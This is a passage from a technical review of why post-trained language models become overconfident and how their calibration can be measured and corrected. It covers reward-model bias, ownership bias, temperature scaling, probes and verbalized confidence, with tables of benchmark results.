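| Llama 3.1 (Tülu 3), 8B | 62.3% → 64.1% | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.069 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 43.4% → 44.8% | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.033 |
| Olmo 2, 7B | 62.1% → 66.1% | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.023 |
| Mistral, 7B | 63.3% → 65.1% | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.042 |

ECE fell much further than the small gains in accuracy can explain, and it also fell on the unfamiliar exam. The training improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, the only kind tested, and barely changed the models' scores in tests of conversational quality. But this is weak evidence that preference collapse causes overconfidence, because supervised training on exam questions would probably correct overconfidence on similar questions whatever its cause.

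A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The penalty sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and pulls the model's top probability on each question towards the accuracy in its bin. Accuracy on the mixed test rose to between 60% and 85%, while ECE fell to between 0.05 and 0.10. A gain of around 20 points from 3,000 questions is surprisingly large for models of this size, and on ARC-Challenge this version was about as accurate as the simpler one, so it would be worth checking for overlap between the training and test questions.

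Xiao and colleagues explain the second version's higher ECE with a theory of two regimes, separated by a threshold that they define as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Only a model below the threshold can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. This follows from the definition, and they leave open how to find the threshold for a real model. Calibration doesn't inherently require losing accuracy, because one can usually lower a model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. Any real trade-off would have to come from limits on what the network can represent or learn.

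Preference collapse also leaves some facts unexplained. If the rewards were unrelated to the truth, they would often move probability to a wrong answer and lower accuracy, but post-trained models usually do about as well as their base models on multiple-choice exams. The reward must therefore mostly favour answers that are right or that already had the highest probability. It also isn't obvious why comparisons between whole replies to ordinary requests should affect the choice between B and C in an exam. And collapse can't explain why some models become overconfident after instruction tuning, before any preference training. A more direct test of the theory would be to train copies of a model with different values of $\beta$. If collapse is the cause, overconfidence should grow as $\beta$ shrinks.

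### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

Leng and colleagues looked for a cause in the reward model. They used RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10 and attached a random confidence score to each response, using 0 to 3 for low confidence and 7 to 10 for high.

The reward models consistently scored a response higher when it came with a higher confidence number than when the same response came with a lower one, even if it was a rejected response. When the chosen response had low confidence and the rejected one had high confidence, they scored the rejected response above the chosen one much more often than when neither had a number. All the reward models tested had this bias, to varying degrees, and it was weaker without the instruction to state confidence.

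A rejected response isn't necessarily wrong, though. One in the data sensibly describes how to clean a car, and high confidence in it might be reasonable. The experiment shows that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high numerical confidence, but it doesn't measure how often they reward confidence in false answers. This tendency probably didn't come directly from people's choices, since the usual training data for reward models rarely includes stated confidence. The reward models may have learned to score an assertive tone highly and extended this to the numbers, but that is conjecture.

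The researchers then compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) and the other with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the instruction-tuned models' confidence scores covered a fairly wide range before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterward. The pattern was similar on the other five datasets.

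Their main experiment gives a more complicated picture. These are the ECEs of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| Dataset | Instruction-tuned | PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
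| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional exams from MMLU | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but for Llama 3 it lowered ECE on four of these six datasets, and on five of the six when the model reasoned first. ECE usually fell because accuracy rose by more than average confidence did. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, PPO raised average confidence in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Average confidence was already between 86% and 99% before PPO, so most of the overconfidence in this model's stated numbers came from earlier training.

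The results for PPO with confidence requests are better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. In this version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the uncorrected reward model graded the replies. By the same calculation, average confidence rose to about 99% or 100% on all six datasets. The AUROC of the stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.52, so it had become almost useless for finding errors. The effect was weaker in Mistral 7B, which the researchers trained with a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The bias seems able to do severe damage when preference training includes explicit confidence scores, but much less when it doesn't.

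### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs to know which answers are right. PPO-M retrains the reward model on responses with high and low confidence scores attached. If $c$ is the chosen response, $j$ the rejected one, and the superscripts mark high and low confidence, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(R(c^{\text{high}}) - R(c^{\text{low}})\right) - \log\sigma\left(R(j^{\text{low}}) - R(j^{\text{high}})\right)$$

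where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence in good responses and low confidence in bad ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the reply, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

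$$\hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

A reply that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it is 0.1. For a reply that scores 1 below the average, the gain and loss are reversed.

Both corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, lowered ECE on all six datasets and left conversational quality about the same. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. But stated confidence became little or no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.545 for PPO, 0.556 for PPO-M and 0.542 for PPO-C across the six datasets, so ECE fell mostly because the models reported lower confidence overall. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model answered about 10% of the problems correctly but still reported an average confidence of roughly 90%.

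The PPO-C formula also has a flaw that would matter with longer training. Its bonus is linear in the confidence $s$, so the best confidence is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the expected reward is above average. Reporting 0.7 is therefore never the best choice, even when the answer has a 70% chance of being right. A reward based on the Brier score would make 0.7 the best report in that case.

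The DPO version of PPO-M, which adds the same two confidence comparisons to the DPO loss, seems more promising. In Mistral 7B, it lowered ECE from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA. It also raised AUROC on all six datasets when the model answered directly, from an average of 0.553 to 0.609, so the model's confidence was lower and also better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

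As a control, the researchers gave the same Mistral model more ordinary DPO on the chosen and rejected responses, without the confidence comparisons. ECE also fell on all six datasets. On CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.177 to 0.116, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. So preference training doesn't always increase overconfidence in the confidence scores models state, and the choice of data may matter as much as the objective.

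A reward model's bias towards high stated confidence also doesn't directly explain why answer probabilities become too high. The bias could make a model write "Confidence: 10" more often without changing its probability of answering B. In Olmo 2, DPO made token probabilities less calibrated but stated confidence more calibrated, and this bias alone would not explain either change.

### Answers in the model's own turn

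Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed each of the four options of an MMLU question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message, and asked the post-trained model how confident it was that the answer was right. The answers were identical in the two conditions, so a model that judged only the answer should have given the same confidence in both.

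Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for a stated percentage and 0.268 for stated phrases. The researchers call this "ownership bias". The bias varied greatly between models. For stated phrases, the difference was 0.461 in Qwen3 30B and 0.025 in Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, had the same bias, with differences of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 for the three measures. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would be expected to have the opposite effect.

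To reduce the bias, the researchers suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. This requires no training or access to the model's weights. The table gives average ECEs for the six open models on MMLU. The last column subtracts the average reduction from the ECE in the normal chat format:

| Measure | Base model | Post-trained, normal chat format | Post-trained, answer in user's message |
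|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Stated phrases | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Reframing closed about half of the average gap between the base and post-trained models for P(True), most of it for percentages, and more than all of it for phrases. The results varied widely between models, though. With P(True), both Llama models ended up about as well calibrated as their base models or slightly better, but Gemma 3 4B still had an ECE of about 0.40, compared with 0.02 for its base model.

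The reframed confidence is still too high. Exactly one option is right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 198% to 315% across measures when the options appeared as the assistant's answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. After reframing, the average Brier score was about 0.21 for P(True) and 0.35 for percentages. A model that always reported 25% would have scored 0.1875, which is better.

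Some of the bias may be reasonable. If a model usually answers 75% of questions correctly, its choice of an option is good evidence for that option. The MMLU test placed every option in the assistant's turn, so three quarters of the model's supposed answers were wrong and this evidence became misleading. But the same pattern appeared when models wrote their own answers. On GSM8K, placing answers in the assistant's turn raised P(True) by 0.195 on average and its ECE by 0.142. The models therefore seem to give too much weight to having produced an answer, even when they did produce it.

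The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The assistant version asked for a percentage confidence that "your answer" was correct, while the user version asked about "the answer". The two versions also introduced the question differently. Testing all combinations of wording and position would separate these effects.

It is also unclear whether post-training causes the bias. The main results cover only post-trained models, and a base model might also give higher confidence to answers in an assistant's turn. Base models learn from text in which people defend their own earlier statements, and the training data of recent ones may include conversations with assistants. If a base model had the same bias, it could still make chatbots overconfident, because people use them in a format that triggers it. But it wouldn't explain why confidence rises during post-training.

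To test this, one could give base models the same questions as plain-text transcripts with labelled speakers, and give post-trained models identical transcripts without the chat template. Repeating the test on saved copies of Olmo 2 from each training stage would show whether the bias first appears, or grows, after instruction tuning or after DPO. The bias could only explain overconfidence in P(True) and stated confidence. When researchers measure the probability of an answer letter directly, the model hasn't answered yet, so its own turn contains nothing for it to favour.

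## Is the model's information about correctness lost, or only rescaled?

An overconfident model may still assign higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. In that case, post-training has only changed the scale of its confidence, and a simple correction can restore calibration. If post-training has instead scrambled the ranking, so that confidence no longer indicates which answers are likely to be right, rescaling can't recover that information.

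Suppose a pretrained model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives 80% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% to the other 50, of which 30 are right. The model is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.62. Suppose post-training then leaves the answers unchanged but raises every 80% to 97% and every 60% to 73%. The model is now overconfident, but anyone who knows the rule can convert its confidence back without losing any information.

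Suppose instead that post-training assigns the 97% and 73% confidences at random. About 70% of the answers in each group are right, so the best available correction is to report 70% for every answer. ECE falls to zero, just as it does when the order survives, but AUROC is only 0.5. A low ECE after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that the information survived. The Brier score is only slightly better when the order survives (0.20 against 0.21).

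The natural test is to compare AUROC before and after post-training, because rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences can't change it. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses the same fact to show that one predictor's advantage over another includes better ranking. But post-training also changes the answers, so the two AUROCs may describe different sets of right and wrong answers. A cleaner test would have both models score the same answers. Most comparisons of base and post-trained models, including the one by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, rely on ECE and Brier scores, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

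### One temperature for three tests

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by a number $T$. This is the same as raising each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing which option comes first.

In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model had looked very miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three different evaluations, so the repair didn't depend on fitting each one separately. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix. If RLHF had completely scrambled the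 model's ranking of answers, changing the temperature couldn't have repaired its calibration, but calibration curves alone can't show whether part of that ranking was lost.

It may seem surprising that one number could undo so much training. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, each answer has its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Suppose the reward rises with the log of the old probability, so that $r = k \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus a constant. Then

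$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(k/\beta) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 + k/\beta}$$

RLHF has then raised the old probabilities to a power, and a temperature of $T = 1 + k/\beta$ reverses this exactly. A temperature of 2.5 corresponds to $k/\beta = 1.5$. In a choice between two answers, it has these effects:

| Probability after RLHF | Probability at temperature 2.5 |
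|---|---|
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

The assumption about the reward is fairly reasonable. If a model is calibrated, its likely answers are right more often, so people will tend to prefer them. In the earlier example where people always preferred the right answer, the reward gap of log 1.5 equals the log of the model's 60/40 odds, so $k = 1$. Kadavath and colleagues also mention earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature, as they would if RLHF raised the probabilities to a power.

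Real rewards depend on other things too, such as tone and format. Suppose the reward has an extra part $s$ that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. The same temperature then leaves

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{s/(\beta + k)}$$

before rescaling. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $k = 0.75$, the right temperature is still 2.5, but a difference of 1 in $s$ multiplies the odds by about 2.2. An answer that started at 60% would come out at 77% if $s$ favoured it and at 40% if $s$ favoured the alternative. Since $s$ varies from question to question, this scrambles the ranking, and no temperature can remove it.

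Temperature scaling can also slightly change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gives its top option 85% on one question and splits the rest equally among three others. On another question, it gives 80% to one option and 20% to the only other option. At a temperature of 2.5, the 85% becomes 51% and the 80% becomes 64%. So AUROC may change a little after temperature scaling, even though the model's choices stay the same.

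### The best temperature depends on the task

If a model gives 90% confidence to its answers on two tests but gets 68% right on one and 37% on the other, no single rescaling of the 90% can be correct for both. Kadavath and colleagues' three evaluations may simply have needed similar corrections.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature to each of several chat models on a general set of instructions and responses, then tested it on other tasks. They also trained an extra network layer to choose a separate temperature for every token from the model's internal activations. These are the ECEs for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

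| Test | Accuracy | No correction | One temperature | A temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67.9% | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| MMLU | 53.2% | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| TruthfulQA | 36.8% | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

The same temperature removed more than half of the error on TriviaQA, about a quarter on MMLU and less than a tenth on TruthfulQA. Xie and colleagues point out that the words that answer a question are a small part of ordinary text, so a temperature fitted to all tokens may be wrong for those words. This is a problem with the fitting data, and a temperature fitted to exam answers might have done better on MMLU. But this problem can't explain why the correction worked so much better on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA, since models wrote free answers on both.

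The per-token method gives lower ECEs but does less well on Brier score. On TriviaQA it scored 0.200, no better than with no correction and worse than the 0.185 from a single temperature. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.267, while a constant confidence of 36.8% would have scored 0.233. So some of the reduction in ECE probably came with weaker separation of right answers from wrong ones. The method can weaken this separation because it changes the confidence of different answers by different amounts.

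The temperature can also be much higher than 2.5. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) covers 554 choices that GPT-4.1 made in an image-based collaboration task. The model's average confidence was 97%, but only 53% of its choices were right. The best temperature was 16.5, which would turn 95% confidence in a two-way choice into 54%. This lowered average confidence to 53%, matching accuracy, and cut ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. AUROC changed little, from 0.644 to 0.623.

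An ECE of 0.157 is still high for a model whose average confidence is right. The model remained overconfident about some choices and became underconfident about others. The corrected Brier score was 0.271, worse than the 0.249 from always reporting 53%. The AUROC shows that the ranking contained some information, but one temperature couldn't turn that ranking into useful probabilities. A more flexible curve fitted to the confidences might have done better, though it would need more questions with known answers.

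### How well chat models' probabilities rank their answers

Plaut and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that useful rankings exist after post-training. They tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to). They asked each question in two phrasings, without solved examples, for about 600,000 prompts in total. They measured each model's confidence as the probability of its answer letter.

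The models were consistently overconfident, but almost all of them ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance:

| Chat model | Average accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
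| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

AUROC correlated strongly with accuracy (0.83), but calibration error did not correlate significantly with accuracy (−0.21). AUROC correlated less strongly with parameter count (0.58 for the 12 models of known size). Plaut and colleagues expect AUROC, but not calibration, to keep improving as models become more capable.

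Some of the trend in AUROC may reflect guessing. A model can't distinguish its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so its AUROC would be imperfect even if it identified every guess. Suppose a model can reliably answer 40% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets 55% right, and its AUROC can't exceed about 0.86. If it can reliably answer 80%, it gets 85% right and the limit is about 0.97. This makes the strong correlation less surprising, though most models were far below these limits.

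The models' confidence rankings were good enough to be useful. In a follow-up, each model could decline to answer when its confidence was below a threshold, which the researchers set using only 20 questions with known answers. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and declining scored 0. The option to decline raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions from 1.7 to 27.0, and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5. This worked without recalibrating the models, because the method only requires the confidences to be in roughly the right order.

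Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about uncertainty without erasing it. I think their results rule out complete erasure but not partial loss, because they tested only chat models. A chat model with an AUROC of 0.70 could have had an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.85 before post-training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR both had around 67% accuracy, but their AUROCs were 0.757 and 0.599. This difference might come from post-training, but it might equally have existed in the base models.

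### Using the pretrained model as a reference

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Since pretrained models tend to be better calibrated, one could instead choose the temperature that makes a post-trained model's confidence resemble its base model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this and found that the simplest version often made the post-trained model underconfident.

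The problem comes from questions where the two models choose different answers. Suppose the base model gives A 50% and B 30%, while the post-trained model gives B 90%. Matching the distributions pushes the post-trained model's confidence in B towards 30%. But post-training generally improves accuracy, so B may well be right more than 30% of the time. Enough such questions make the temperature far too high.

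Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. If $p$ is the base model's distribution and $q_\tau$ is the post-trained model's at temperature $\tau$, the method minimizes

$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{same answer}\}\cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, q_\tau\right)$$

averaged over unlabelled questions. On MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, this cut the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086 and that of Llama 3 70B from 0.129 to 0.078. Temperatures fitted with known answers gave 0.097 and 0.084. (MMLU has few validation questions per subject, so the labelled version was at a disadvantage.) The reference doesn't even have to be the model's own ancestor. The pretrained Gemma 3 12B model served to reduce GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

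The same study contains a useful before-and-after comparison, although its purpose was only to show that the method works on different kinds of post-training. The models are successive versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from the Allen Institute for AI, tested on the medical exams:

| Llama 3.1 8B after | ECE, before → after correction | Brier, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
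| Instruction tuning | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO made the model much more overconfident, but after the correction its Brier score was almost the same as the instruction-tuned version's. If DPO had made the ranking worse, the corrected Brier score should have been worse too, unless an increase in accuracy hid the loss. In this model, the damage from DPO seems to have been almost entirely a change of scale. The comparison starts after instruction tuning, so it can't show how that stage affected the ranking.

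Other results are less reassuring about preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* reports a lower AUROC after DPO. DPO may have damaged the ranking, or practice at self-assessment may have improved it in the supervised version. Xiao and colleagues also found that supervised training on exam questions greatly reduced confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased it in right ones. Raising the temperature above 1 would have lowered both, so this training must have improved the ranking. It could have recovered information that DPO had hidden, or taught the models more about exams.

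Ignoring all disagreements also wastes a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that base and post-trained models typically disagreed on 29% of medical exam questions and 47% of mathematical word problems. Including some of these disagreements improved calibration, but including nearly all of them made it worse again. SupportCal therefore gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the base model gives the post-trained model's answer almost as much probability as its own top answer, and other pretrained models of similar size do too. For example, if the base model gives the post-trained model's answer 40% and its own top answer 50%, the ratio is 40/50 = 0.8. If the same ratio averages 0.5 in the other pretrained models, the weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

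Across 12 models on the medical exams, SupportCal had an average ECE of 0.051, compared with 0.067 for the method that uses only agreements. Across seven models on the word problems, the averages were 0.057 and 0.078. These gains are modest compared with the gain from using any sensible temperature. For example, Gemma 3 12B's ECE fell from 0.380 without correction to 0.054 with agreements only and 0.045 with SupportCal.

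*SupportCal* also gives the exact condition under which disagreements make the best temperature infinite. This happens when the post-trained model's logits, averaged using the base model's probabilities as weights, are no higher than their unweighted average. Luo, Wang and colleagues had claimed that it happens on any question where the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, but that isn't always true with more than two options. Suppose the post-trained model narrowly prefers A to B and rules out C and D, while the base model gives B 80% and A 20%. The models disagree and A gets less than an equal share (25%), but the best temperature is finite because A and B both have above-average logits.

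Relying on agreements can also introduce bias, because a base model that is calibrated over all questions may not be calibrated on those where another model agrees with it. Agreement is evidence that an answer is right, particularly if the other model is better informed, so the base model's confidence may be too low on those questions. Where the models disagree, its confidence may be too high for the post-trained model's answers. These errors can partly cancel, which may be why a method with this bias still performs well.

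Tan and colleagues correct the post-trained model's confidence by reporting the base model's probability instead. To avoid running the base model each time, they also train a small projection that converts the post-trained model's final internal activations into those of the base model. Unlike adjusting a temperature, substituting the base model's confidence can completely change how answers are ranked, for better or worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, across five Qwen3 models and five datasets, confidence from the base model did poorly compared with agreement among repeated answers. So a base model's confidence can be about right on average but still do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, perhaps especially when the post-trained model has learned to reason in ways the base model can't follow.

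### Correctness signals in hidden states

Information about correctness can also remain inside a model without appearing in its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such information in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They asked each question 50 times and measured the fraction of answers that were correct. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict that fraction before the model began to answer, which is the same target as for P(IK).

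In the base version of Qwen2.5, the probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. A second probe, trained on activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, with a cosine below 0.04. The model's activations contained information about its chances of success, but its stated confidence seemed to depend on something else.

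In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine this low means only that the two directions are about as unrelated as random ones. Miao and Ungar checked this by comparing 10 directions for each quantity and got nearly the same result as for random sets. But when they defined each direction as the difference between average activations on high and low cases, the cosine reached 0.26. Stated confidence and accuracy may therefore be less separate than the low cosine suggests.

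When the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, this second cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to reasoning that contaminates the confidence rating. But their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave one. The instruction to solve the problem must have changed the activations by itself, and that needs a different explanation.

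They then used the probe to correct what the models stated. To find a steering direction, they gave the same questions with 11 different instructions about how confident to be, and subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high. Adding this direction during generation raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. On competition mathematics, different amounts of steering moved Llama 3.1's average stated confidence from 45% to anywhere between 18% and 86%. The full method chose the amount for each question so that the stated confidence would match the probe's prediction:

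| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The probe has to be trained on questions with known answers, and steering then makes the model write down roughly the number that the probe has already produced. Reporting the probe's number directly would avoid the 50 steered samples per question. The probe may also need retraining for new kinds of question, since the similar directions in *No Answer Needed* didn't transfer from trivia to mathematics.

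Steering directions from the base models also changed stated confidence in the instruction-tuned versions. In the tuned Llama model, they moved average stated confidence from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%. Miao and Ungar therefore suggest that post-trained models may be overconfident because they fail to express information about correctness that they still have. But steering could change stated confidence even if that information were gone. One could test their suggestion by training the accuracy probe on both versions of each model and comparing how well it predicts success on the same questions.

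## Does asking for confidence in words recover what was lost?

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but most users can't fit a temperature to it or train a probe on its activations. In some large commercial models, the confidence they stated was clearly better calibrated than the agreement among their repeated answers. In small open models, it was usually worse calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer. In nearly every model, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

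In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans believed they were the first to get a model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, training it to state its accuracy on each type of problem as its confidence. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. On these questions, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for the untuned model's answer probability. On multiplication and division, the answer probability was better (0.104 against 0.155). So a model can learn to state useful confidence, at least on arithmetic, but this one needed training or dozens of examples. *ConfTuner* (2025) replaced the fixed confidence targets with a loss based on a proper scoring rule.

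### Asking without training

Tian and colleagues asked whether preference-trained models could state calibrated confidence without being trained to do so. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B chat on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and on all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 checked whether each one matched the reference answer.

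In the simplest prompt, the model gave its best guess and the probability that it was correct in one reply. A two-stage prompt asked for the answer first and for the probability in a second turn. Other prompts asked for two or four guesses, each with its own probability, and the researchers scored whichever guess got the highest one. These are the ECEs for GPT-3.5:

| Measure of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
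|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated, one guess, one reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated, two guesses, one reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Stated, four guesses, one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Stated, one guess, second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Stated, four guesses, second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

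The benefit of asking for stated confidence depended heavily on the prompt. With one guess, stated confidence had half the expected calibration error (ECE) of sampled agreement on TriviaQA, but only slightly less on SciQ and TruthfulQA. With four guesses in one reply, ECE was 55% to 75% lower than that of sampled agreement on all three. When the model gave one guess and then stated its confidence in a second turn, ECE on SciQ was higher than that of sampled agreement. Asking the model to reason before answering didn't help either.

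Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where studies found that people become less overconfident after they consider alternatives. The prompt may also lower the model's stated confidence simply because four different answers can't reasonably each get a probability of 90%. That would push the top number down even if the model were no better at telling whether its answer is right.

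Asking for four guesses also worked better than fitting a temperature. After temperature scaling, GPT-3.5's sampled agreement had ECEs of 0.097, 0.180 and 0.317 on the three datasets. Its stated confidence had a lower ECE on all three and needed no questions with known answers.

Sampled agreement is a weak baseline because Tian and colleagues drew only 10 samples per question, which exaggerates agreement. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the more common one will make up about 62% of 10 samples on average, because the larger share can never be below half. This probably isn't the main cause of the large errors, since taking 20 samples from GPT-3.5 didn't meaningfully improve its calibration. Tian and colleagues also sampled the Claude models with the default top-p of 0.7, which drops the least likely tokens. This makes the samples agree more often than if they were drawn from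 the model's full probabilities, so it probably makes the Claude baseline more overconfident.

### A partial recovery

The other four models had these ECEs, with stated confidence given in the same reply as the guesses:

| Model | Dataset | Sampled agreement | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
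| | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| | SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

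Stating confidence in a single guess worked worse than sampled agreement on SciQ for both Claude models, and slightly worse on TruthfulQA for Claude 1. Asking for four guesses fixed this on SciQ. Across the Claude models and GPT-3.5, four guesses beat sampled agreement in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the other was nearly a tie.

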